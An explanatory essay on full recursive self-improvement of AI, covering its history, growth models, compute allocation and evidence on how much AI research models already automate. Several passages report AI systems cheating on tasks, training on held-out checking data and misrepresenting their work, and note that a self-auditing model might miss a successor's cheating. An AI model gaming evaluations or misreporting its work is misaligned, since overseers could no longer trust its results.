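# Full recursive self-improvement of AI: why compute would set the pace, and what it might unlock

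## What does full recursive self-improvement mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better AI system, which then builds a better one still. Developers already use AI to help make AI, but people choose the problems and judge the results. The process becomes *full* when AI systems do all AI research and development, with no human research labour. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic similarly defined it as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor autonomously. They wrote that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable, but that one could arrive sooner than most institutions expect.

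In one of the three futures Favaro and Clark sketch, the trend stalls. Growth that looks exponential today may turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, because the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from training on more data with more compute (the available computing hardware and the calculations it can perform in a given time). Chip factories and power grids could also grow too slowly to sustain the trend. Favaro and Clark include this future for completeness but think it unlikely, since every capability they can measure is still improving. Even if progress stalled, they would expect large changes. In the first weeks of one security project, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them became the slow part.

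They think the evidence points to a future of compounding gains under human direction. AI systems would do most AI development, while people would set the research directions and decide which results to trust. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000.

In the remaining scenario, AI systems also acquire the judgement, which closes the loop. The pace of AI progress is then "determined entirely by the availability of compute", or by how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. People turn to overseeing and checking an expanding "virtual lab". In this scenario, Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Capable models might solve it, or the rare faults of today's models might compound as each generation builds the next. Favaro and Clark don't assign probabilities to the three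 scenarios, and Anthropic has a stake in the field it is describing.

### Where the idea came from

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

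The name came later, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it and may have coined it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used it to define a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself. Yudkowsky pictured a single program rewriting its own code, discussed which programming languages would suit the job, and thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. In December 2008 he argued more generally that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when turned on itself. According to a LessWrong summary of the 2008 post, progress at anything like a human pace was extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson argued against him at length, and their publisher later collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky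 treated the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

The process developers have in mind today resembles a laboratory more than a program editing itself. AI systems would write the training code, run the experiments and train a new model. This has led some critics to ask what the "self" refers to. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that AI agents now run as many copies of the same trained model. He compares a closed loop of them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where the signal degrades into noise because nothing new enters. The definition doesn't need a self, because it requires only that AI systems do the whole job. But Salvaggio's concern still applies, since copies of one model may not supply enough variety of ideas to do that job well. Only experiments can settle whether they do.

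### Four things that people confuse

The term's meaning has also broadened. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) applies it to everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work. Other writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on narrower terms. Most of the group are academic economists, and the lead author works at METR, which evaluates AI models.

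| Term | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's output today becomes an input to the same system tomorrow | Whether the loop is strong enough to matter |
| Automatable research | AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers | Whether anyone hands the work over; regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs |
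| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep progress speeding up, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities go to infinity in a finite time | Where the real process departs from the mathematics |

Full recursive self-improvement, in these terms, means that research can be automated and a developer has actually automated it. This definition does not specify how fast progress must be, so a laboratory could run with no human researchers and still make slower progress each year.

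Good went straight from automatable research to an explosion, without accounting for how much harder research may get as it advances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine takes a year to design a successor 10% better than itself, and that a machine 10% better does research 10% faster. Suppose also that the easy ideas are found first, so each further 10% gain takes 20% more work than the one before. The second step then takes 1.20/1.10 years, or about 13 months, and the eleventh takes 29 months. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, and this continues forever, but progress keeps slowing down.

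If the work grows by 10% at each step, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, so every step takes a year and capability grows exponentially at 10% a year. If the work grows by only 5%, each step is shorter than the last. The eleventh takes less than eight months, and the infinite series of steps adds up to 1/(1 − 1.05/1.10) = 22 years, by which time capability has, in theory, become infinite.

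Good's premise holds in all three cases, so it cannot determine which one occurs. That depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the researchers improve, and Good assumes an answer when he writes "unquestionably". Yudkowsky's choice between a flatline and a "FOOM" is also too stark, because it leaves out the slowing case, in which capability rises without limit, a little faster than a straight line.

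There is some historical support for the slowing case. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Economists who model this distinguish two effects, which Ord explains. "Fishing-out" means that later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. "Stepping-on-toes" means that twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. AI progress could still accelerate despite both effects, because better AI software also amounts to more and better researchers. Whether that outweighs the rising difficulty is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop may also weaken if it runs short of something AI cannot supply, such as compute or data.

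Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will become infinite; the models are useful for describing growth before they break down. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Much depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. If every generation had to take at least a month, the explosive case above would settle into exponential growth of 10% a month, which would still triple capability every year.

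### Compute and what it buys

An AI company uses compute in three ways. *Training compute* produces the final model. *Experimental compute* runs trials of research ideas, most of which never reach a product. *Inference compute* runs finished models, whether they are answering customers or doing research inside the company.

Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Research used little compute for inference until coding agents arrived. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. No laboratory publishes enough to show how large that share is now. The share matters because a chip cannot run an AI researcher and that researcher's experiment at the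 same time.

AI progress depends on better algorithms as well as better hardware. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability, so if a new method reaches the same level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Between 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and 2026, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700, or roughly 2.5 per year. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates, which range from 1.5 times a year for the main text-prediction stage of training in small models to ten times a year for the whole process of making a model.

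*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Since 2010, the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If software efficiency also triples in a year, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold. A self-improvement loop made purely of software is conceivable because better algorithms can raise effective compute without more chips.

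The multiplication rests on the shaky assumption that a tenfold gain in software is equivalent to a tenfold gain in hardware at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped mostly in very large training runs. If algorithmic progress inherently works this way, new algorithms would bring smaller and smaller gains on a fixed stock of chips. But developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs.

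### Two measures of capability

Arguments about acceleration depend on a measure of how capable models are. One such measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes on software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two years later. A model may finish such tasks much faster than a human would. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which it said was near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure.

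The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. A point has no meaning on its own, but the index rises by roughly the same number of points each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data is about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

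Both measures rely on tasks that are easy to set and score. A model could improve on them, and even get better at optimising algorithms, without getting better at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by distinguishing "narrow" from "broad" capabilities.

### Amdahl's law

The last of the basic ideas comes from computer engineering. Amdahl's law is the rule that the parts of a process that do not speed up cap the speed of the whole. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

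S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a ten-hour job became instantaneous, the remaining hour would limit the overall speedup to ten times. If that 90% instead went ten times faster, the job would take 1.9 hours, making it about 5.3 times faster overall.

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As Claude wrote more of the code, human review became the new bottleneck. The law would also limit the speed of research if people kept directing it, whereas closing the loop would remove that limit. Favaro and Clark imagine people keeping a single-digit percentage of the work, which would be setting directions. If that share is 5% and people do it no faster than before, research can speed up at most twentyfold, however good the models become. This limit is a little too strict, because it assumes a fixed mix of tasks, and a laboratory could reorganise so that each human decision steers more work.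 But there will still be some limit as long as the research has to wait for people.

Under full recursive self-improvement, AI does all of the research, so human work no longer limits its pace. Trial runs and training runs are still needed, and the hardware determines how long they take.

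## How would an AI system build its successor, and which steps can it already do?

To make a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a laboratory chooses a direction, proposes ideas, writes code and runs small experiments. It then predicts which results will hold at full size, prepares data, carries out the main training run, trains the model further in particular skills, and tests it. An AI system that built its own successor would have to do all of this. In a newsletter, Epoch AI split AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. It calls these ratings subjective, and notes that AI systems might not need to do every task. For example, memos that summarise findings for people may be pointless if AI systems can share results in other ways.

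Anthropic has graded its own work on a scale that Epoch AI proposed, and Favaro and Wright presented the results in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then studied how much of the work in each category AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

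Between March and August 2026, the share of work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a sign of rapid automation. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work. But Claude was not fully autonomous in any category of work, and full recursive self-improvement would require full autonomy in all of them.

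The 26% is a rough figure, because Anthropic's own model graded the work and some tasks matter far more than others. It also isn't a direct measure of speedup. If 26% of the working time fell to zero and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The real speedup could be larger, since AI also speeds up work that people still lead.

### Choosing a direction and proposing ideas

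Choosing a direction means deciding which weakness of the current model to work on and how much compute to allocate to each possible fix. Favaro and Clark report that Claude is still much worse than skilled people at this. Anthropic's staff still set the goals, though they often no longer need to tell Claude how to reach them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this skill. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. This produced 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were fairly consistent. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for a coin toss. A proposal the experts liked might still have failed, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that a choice was right. But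 an automated laboratory would face a similar choice between AI-written proposals.

AI systems can already produce respectable research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops generally set a lower bar than the conferences themselves. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which ideas will work.

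In April 2026 Anthropic published a more demanding test, in which Claude agents ran an open-ended safety project from start to finish. The agents studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for self-improvement because each generation may have to help train a more capable successor. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, for example, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap.

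Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The comparison is somewhat uneven because two people working 40-hour weeks would have had a tenth of the agents' hours. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A more serious obstacle to automating the whole pipeline is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

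### Writing the code

AI systems have taken over more of the coding than of any other step described here. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, a Claude model judged that Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

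People agree less about the quality of the code. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. According to the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, AI-written code is generally sloppier, less reliable and less well understood than human code, and often nobody, including the AI systems, understands well how it fits into a larger system. These flaws do less harm in research than they might elsewhere, because most experiments are small and fairly self-contained. Errors matter more in code that runs a full-scale training job.

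Making code faster is a task with a clear score, and models now do it far better than people. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a speedup of 52 times on this test does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. Comparisons between models, and with the person, are more informative because all of them start from the same code.

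AI systems are less dependable at finding out why something has gone wrong. GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, according to Chan and colleagues. Experienced human researchers can solve these tasks in hours or days. The failures matter more than their number suggests, because an undetected bug can make a good idea look bad or a useless one look good. In a laboratory with no human researchers, a bug that the AI systems could not find might also hold up all the work that depended on fixing it.

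### Running small experiments

A researcher has to decide which experiments to run, carry them out and interpret the results. Models became good at the mechanical part of this work early. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. Choosing experiments well is harder, and it affects how much a laboratory gets out of its compute.

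*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding, using eight research tasks, including choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist prompts designed to trick them. The model being tested described experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, over at most 120 hours. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

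Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a "compute multiplier". If the best expert takes 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Better choices have the same effect as a faster chip. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, at an average cost of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Because results varied widely between tasks, the plausible range runs from 1.15 to 4.37, all of which is above the best expert's multiplier of 1. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03.

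The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching good results, without a matching jump in quality.

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers still had one better habit than Claude Fable 5.1. They began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

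Frontier research also rarely comes with a clear score. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, those drops could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see the scoring method, so a fair comparison would probably give the models higher multipliers.

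Models can also make up for some experiments by thinking more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) between experiments unless the current one finished first, it reached the same scores with about 1.4 times less experimental compute, but the total cost rose 53%. The model predicted numerical results before experiments and decided in advance when to abandon them. The compute saving is uncertain, because the range of plausible values includes no saving.

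### From small experiments to the main training run

A laboratory cannot afford to test every idea at full size, so researchers try each idea at several small sizes and extend the trend, which can mislead them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error starts at 1.00 with the old method and falls by 10% each time compute increases tenfold. With a new method, the error starts at 0.95 but falls by only 8%. The new method is still ahead with a hundred times the compute, at 0.804 against 0.810, but behind with a thousand times the compute, at 0.740 against 0.729, so a researcher who stopped testing at a hundredfold would have picked the wrong method.

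During the main stage of training, developers track *pretraining loss*, which measures a raw model's error in predicting text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after this stage. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some trends from very small runs, but that they may learn little from small experiments about what works as frontier models keep growing.

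There is little public evidence of how well AI systems can make this judgement themselves. In one test that comes close to measuring it, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of the crudest method, which assumes that the next score will equal the last one, and the best accuracy that random variation between runs allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030, a much slower pace than the compute multiplier's. But all of these experiments ran on a single chip, and a frontier laboratory has to predict what will happen on many thousands.

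The next step is preparing the data. Much of it comes from internet text, but Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human demonstrations may also become less useful once models outperform the people giving them. Developers therefore build training environments, which are tasks with automatic checks, such as a programming problem with tests that the code must pass. A model makes many attempts at each task, and training reinforces the ones that succeed.

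An AI researcher would have to invent such tasks and write checks that are hard to cheat. This approach has worked well in mathematics and programming. It also suits AI research, where agents can quickly test whether a change helped. In biology, feedback may have to come from slower and more expensive experiments.

The main training run comes next and can last three months or more. Someone has to keep the chips working, watch for signs that training is going wrong, and fix it when it does. Favaro and Clark describe an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the computers. Claude changed one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally have taken two to three days. But a person had noticed the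 problem and handed it over, and one success doesn't show that Claude could look after a whole run.

### Post-training and evaluation

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. In *post-training*, developers teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave as they intend, largely through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts. An AI system doing this job would have to choose the tasks, set the rewards and notice when an improvement in one skill damages another. Some of the TasteVal tasks cover parts of post-training, such as training an existing model further and predicting what people prefer. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the individual tasks secret so that future models cannot train on them, which means outsiders cannot tell how well models do on post-training specifically.

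An automated laboratory would then have to test the new model to decide whether it was really better than its predecessor and safe to put to work on the next one. People already find this hard. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

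Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, disobey instructions and misrepresent their work. The most common violation on TasteVal, training on the data reserved for checking progress, made up a third of the invalid submissions. An automated auditor found no cheating in the official submissions of four current frontier models. Jaffe and Sherburn think this is partly because they designed the tasks and instructions carefully to prevent cheating.

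The audit may have missed some violations. The auditor ran on Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models it was checking, and people manually confirmed only the submissions it flagged, so they could catch false alarms but not violations it had missed. A fully automated laboratory would face this problem at every generation. If a model raised its successor's score by cheating and the auditor missed it, the laboratory might adopt that successor and use it to build the next one.

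### The dispute over research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Some people think AI lacks it, and that without it AI can assist research but cannot drive it. Others expect taste to improve with training like any other skill. Favaro and Clark lean towards the second view, though they acknowledge that today's training methods and model designs may not be able to produce research taste.

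One test of how well models choose the next step in research used 129 moments from real sessions at Anthropic, all chosen because the researcher had gone off course. Models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's choice was better. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. On another 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

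Combining the two results gives a rough idea of how a model would do if it made every choice. If people make the wrong choice at a fraction *q* of the steps, the model makes the better choice in 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of all cases. This exceeds one half only if people are wrong at more than about 68% of the steps. Hindsight may have exaggerated both results, because the judge knew which human choices had worked out. Even so, the 64% is better evidence that models are improving than that they have overtaken researchers.

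TasteVal is weak evidence for a missing ingredient, because neither the models nor the human experts invented a new structural component. Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model classify 540 of the models' official submissions by originality. None contained a structural component absent from the published literature, and a search of about 1,600 other experiments found none either. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to come up with a new kind of method.

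Favaro and Clark also argue that AI research rarely depends on great inventions. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, work that Claude does well. If they are right, an AI laboratory with mediocre taste could still make progress, at least until it needed a new idea it could not find. They add that models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, but later became good at both.

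The disagreement is about whether models can learn to choose research directions as they have learned to choose experiments. A small experiment produces a score within hours, so developers can collect thousands of examples of good and bad choices. It may take months to find out whether a research direction succeeded, and even then people may disagree. Models may therefore have to apply what they learn from short experiments to much longer projects. TasteVal does not show whether they can, because people chose all eight of its problems.

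## Why would compute set the pace?

If AI systems learned to choose research directions well enough to take over the last of the human work, a laboratory that wanted more research done would need to buy only compute. Today it also needs people, which limits what it can achieve with extra chips.

### Research effort before and after people drop out

AI research currently needs people, experimental compute and inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues combine the three into one quantity, research effort, which has constant returns to scale: a laboratory that doubles all three inputs doubles its research effort. (Whether that doubles the rate of progress is a separate matter, which depends on the returns to research effort.) A simple formula with this property is

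R = L^(1/3) × E^(1/2) × K^(1/6)

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *E* is experimental compute and *K* is the inference compute used for research. The exponents add up to one, which gives constant returns. Each exponent shows how strongly effort responds to one input, so 1% more researchers produce about a third of a percent more effort.

Spending gives a clue to the exponents. A company that wanted the most research for its money would shift spending between salaries and chips until an extra dollar bought the same amount of research from either. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Accounts that Epoch AI collected for 2025 suggest a slightly lower share. Staff made up 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at the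 Chinese developer MiniMax and 28% at its competitor Z.ai, although some of those employees were presumably not researchers. No laboratory publishes the split between experiments and inference, so the other two exponents are invented.

Suppose a laboratory doubles its compute but keeps the same staff. Its research effort rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. With ten times the compute, effort rises by a factor of only about 4.6. Effort grows more slowly than compute because each researcher has more chips to use but the same number of hours to plan experiments and interpret the results.

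Laboratories have eased this problem by hiring, and headcount at the leading companies is estimated to grow two- to threefold a year. They cannot keep that up for long. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier laboratories together employed roughly 10,000 people. If that number tripled every year, it would pass 2.4 million within five years, and skilled researchers take much longer than that to train.

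If AI does all the research, *L* disappears from the formula. Inference compute runs the researchers who replace people, so it takes over their exponent as well as its own:

R = (qK)^(1/2) × E^(1/2)

The new term, *q*, is the amount of research work that each unit of inference compute does. Research needs labour as much as before, but the labour now comes from the same stock of chips as the experiments. A laboratory that doubles its compute therefore doubles both its researchers and its experiments, which doubles its research effort. If compute tripled every year for three years, a laboratory with a fixed human staff would increase its research effort ninefold, and a fully automated one 27-fold.

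These numbers depend on the formula, which may let AI labour substitute for experiments more easily than it could in practice. But doubling compute doubles research effort whatever the exponents are, as long as returns are constant and compute supplies every input.

Compute has already started to replace labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, which would come to more than $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But an agent's day is not yet worth a person's. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully still needed someone to step in at least once.

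### How many researchers could one developer run?

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer's present compute could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI systems were good enough. They divide the number of tokens that the developer can generate in a day by the number that a model uses for one researcher's day of work. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is

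10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for the 500,000 being too high or too low by a factor of ten, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

Epoch AI, whose method they follow, had reached a similar number of tokens in two ways. It first estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI was running models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips, enough for about 10^25 calculations a day. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, those chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Its second estimate was about 20 trillion tokens a day, based on about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, plus traffic from other companies' software.

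The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain, so the table changes only that number and keeps the supply at 10 trillion tokens a day.

| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per day | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 42 million |
| Models' average output in runs of up to eight hours on AI research tasks | 500,000 | 20 million |
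| GPT-5's output on a software task that takes a person an hour, times eight | 800,000 to 8 million | 1.3 to 13 million |

Epoch AI combined the first and last of these with a token supply of about 19 trillion and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

These figures describe a workforce that does not exist yet, because current models cannot do the whole job. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level model would cost about as much to run as today's models do. If it cost ten times as much, the 20 million would fall to 2 million. Expert work might well take more tokens, too. 500,000 tokens would cover only two or three experiments at the 200,000 tokens per experiment that Jaffe and Sherburn required of Claude Opus 5.0.

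The calculation also assumes that OpenAI uses all of its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers, and doesn't account for how similar the ideas from copies of one model might be.

Even a much more pessimistic method gives a large workforce. Some researchers estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 calculations per second. If each AI researcher needed that much computing power around the clock, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 AI researchers, still ten times the staff of all the frontier laboratories combined.

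A bigger problem is that 20 million researchers would have too little compute for their experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in autumn 2025, which leaves about 620,000 for everything except running models. Split among 20 million researchers, that is about 45 minutes of chip time each per day. A single attempt at a TasteVal task could use 40 hours on one H100, which is almost eight weeks of a researcher's share. OpenAI would probably get more done with fewer AI researchers and more compute for each one's experiments.

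### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

A fully automated laboratory would have to divide its compute among AI researchers, experiments, final training runs and paying customers. Until recently, developers spent very little on running AI researchers. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and just under $2 billion on running models, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of documents shown to investors. About $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments in a broad sense, including basic research, generating artificial training data and training models that were never released.

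OpenAI was not unusual in this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final training's share of that spending at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Experiments' share of the calculations performed would be lower than their share of spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do. Serving users has since taken a larger share of total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's compute in 2025 as split about evenly between research and development and serving users.

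Spending on AI researchers then grew very quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference rose a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting or final share, but the starting share must have been 1% or less. If it was 0.1%, for example, it rose to 10%. OpenAI also cautioned that adoption measures like this one do not by themselves measure research progress. The growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month.

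In the formula for a fully automated laboratory, research effort is highest when compute is split in proportion to the exponents, which here means half for AI researchers and half for experiments. A laboratory that gave 10% to AI researchers and 90% to experiments would get 60% of the maximum research effort, since √(0.1 × 0.9) is 0.3 and √(0.5 × 0.5) is 0.5. A split of 30% to 70% would get it 92%. The split therefore doesn't need to be exact, as long as neither side gets far too little compute.

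Nobody knows the true exponents, or how easily thinking can replace experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that a leading company with automated research would use 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5–10% for running the AI researchers. A little evidence supports favouring experiments. The extra thinking that Jaffe and Sherburn required of Claude Opus 5.0 used more compute than it saved, so on those tasks the compute would have been better used for experiments.

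Final training runs and paying customers also compete with research for chips. A final training run yields few new ideas, but the laboratory's AI researchers won't improve until it trains a better model. Serving customers doesn't improve the model much either, but their money helps to buy more chips. It may also become harder to put off. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can supply is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. A developer that kept its chips for research would give up more and more revenue, and would have to persuade investors to make up the difference.

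An episode at OpenAI suggests the company already has more useful experiments than chips to run them on. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Allocations to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

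### Would compute be the only thing that mattered?

Anthropic's Favaro and Clark said the pace would depend "entirely" on the availability of compute, apart from the discovery of efficiencies, which is a large exception. A laboratory that doubles *q* gets twice as many AI researchers from the same chips.

Such efficiency gains have been fast recently. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of that. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the current pace, efficiency gains would enlarge a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

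Counting chips can therefore be misleading. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Better software or chips that happen to suit agents could explain the difference.

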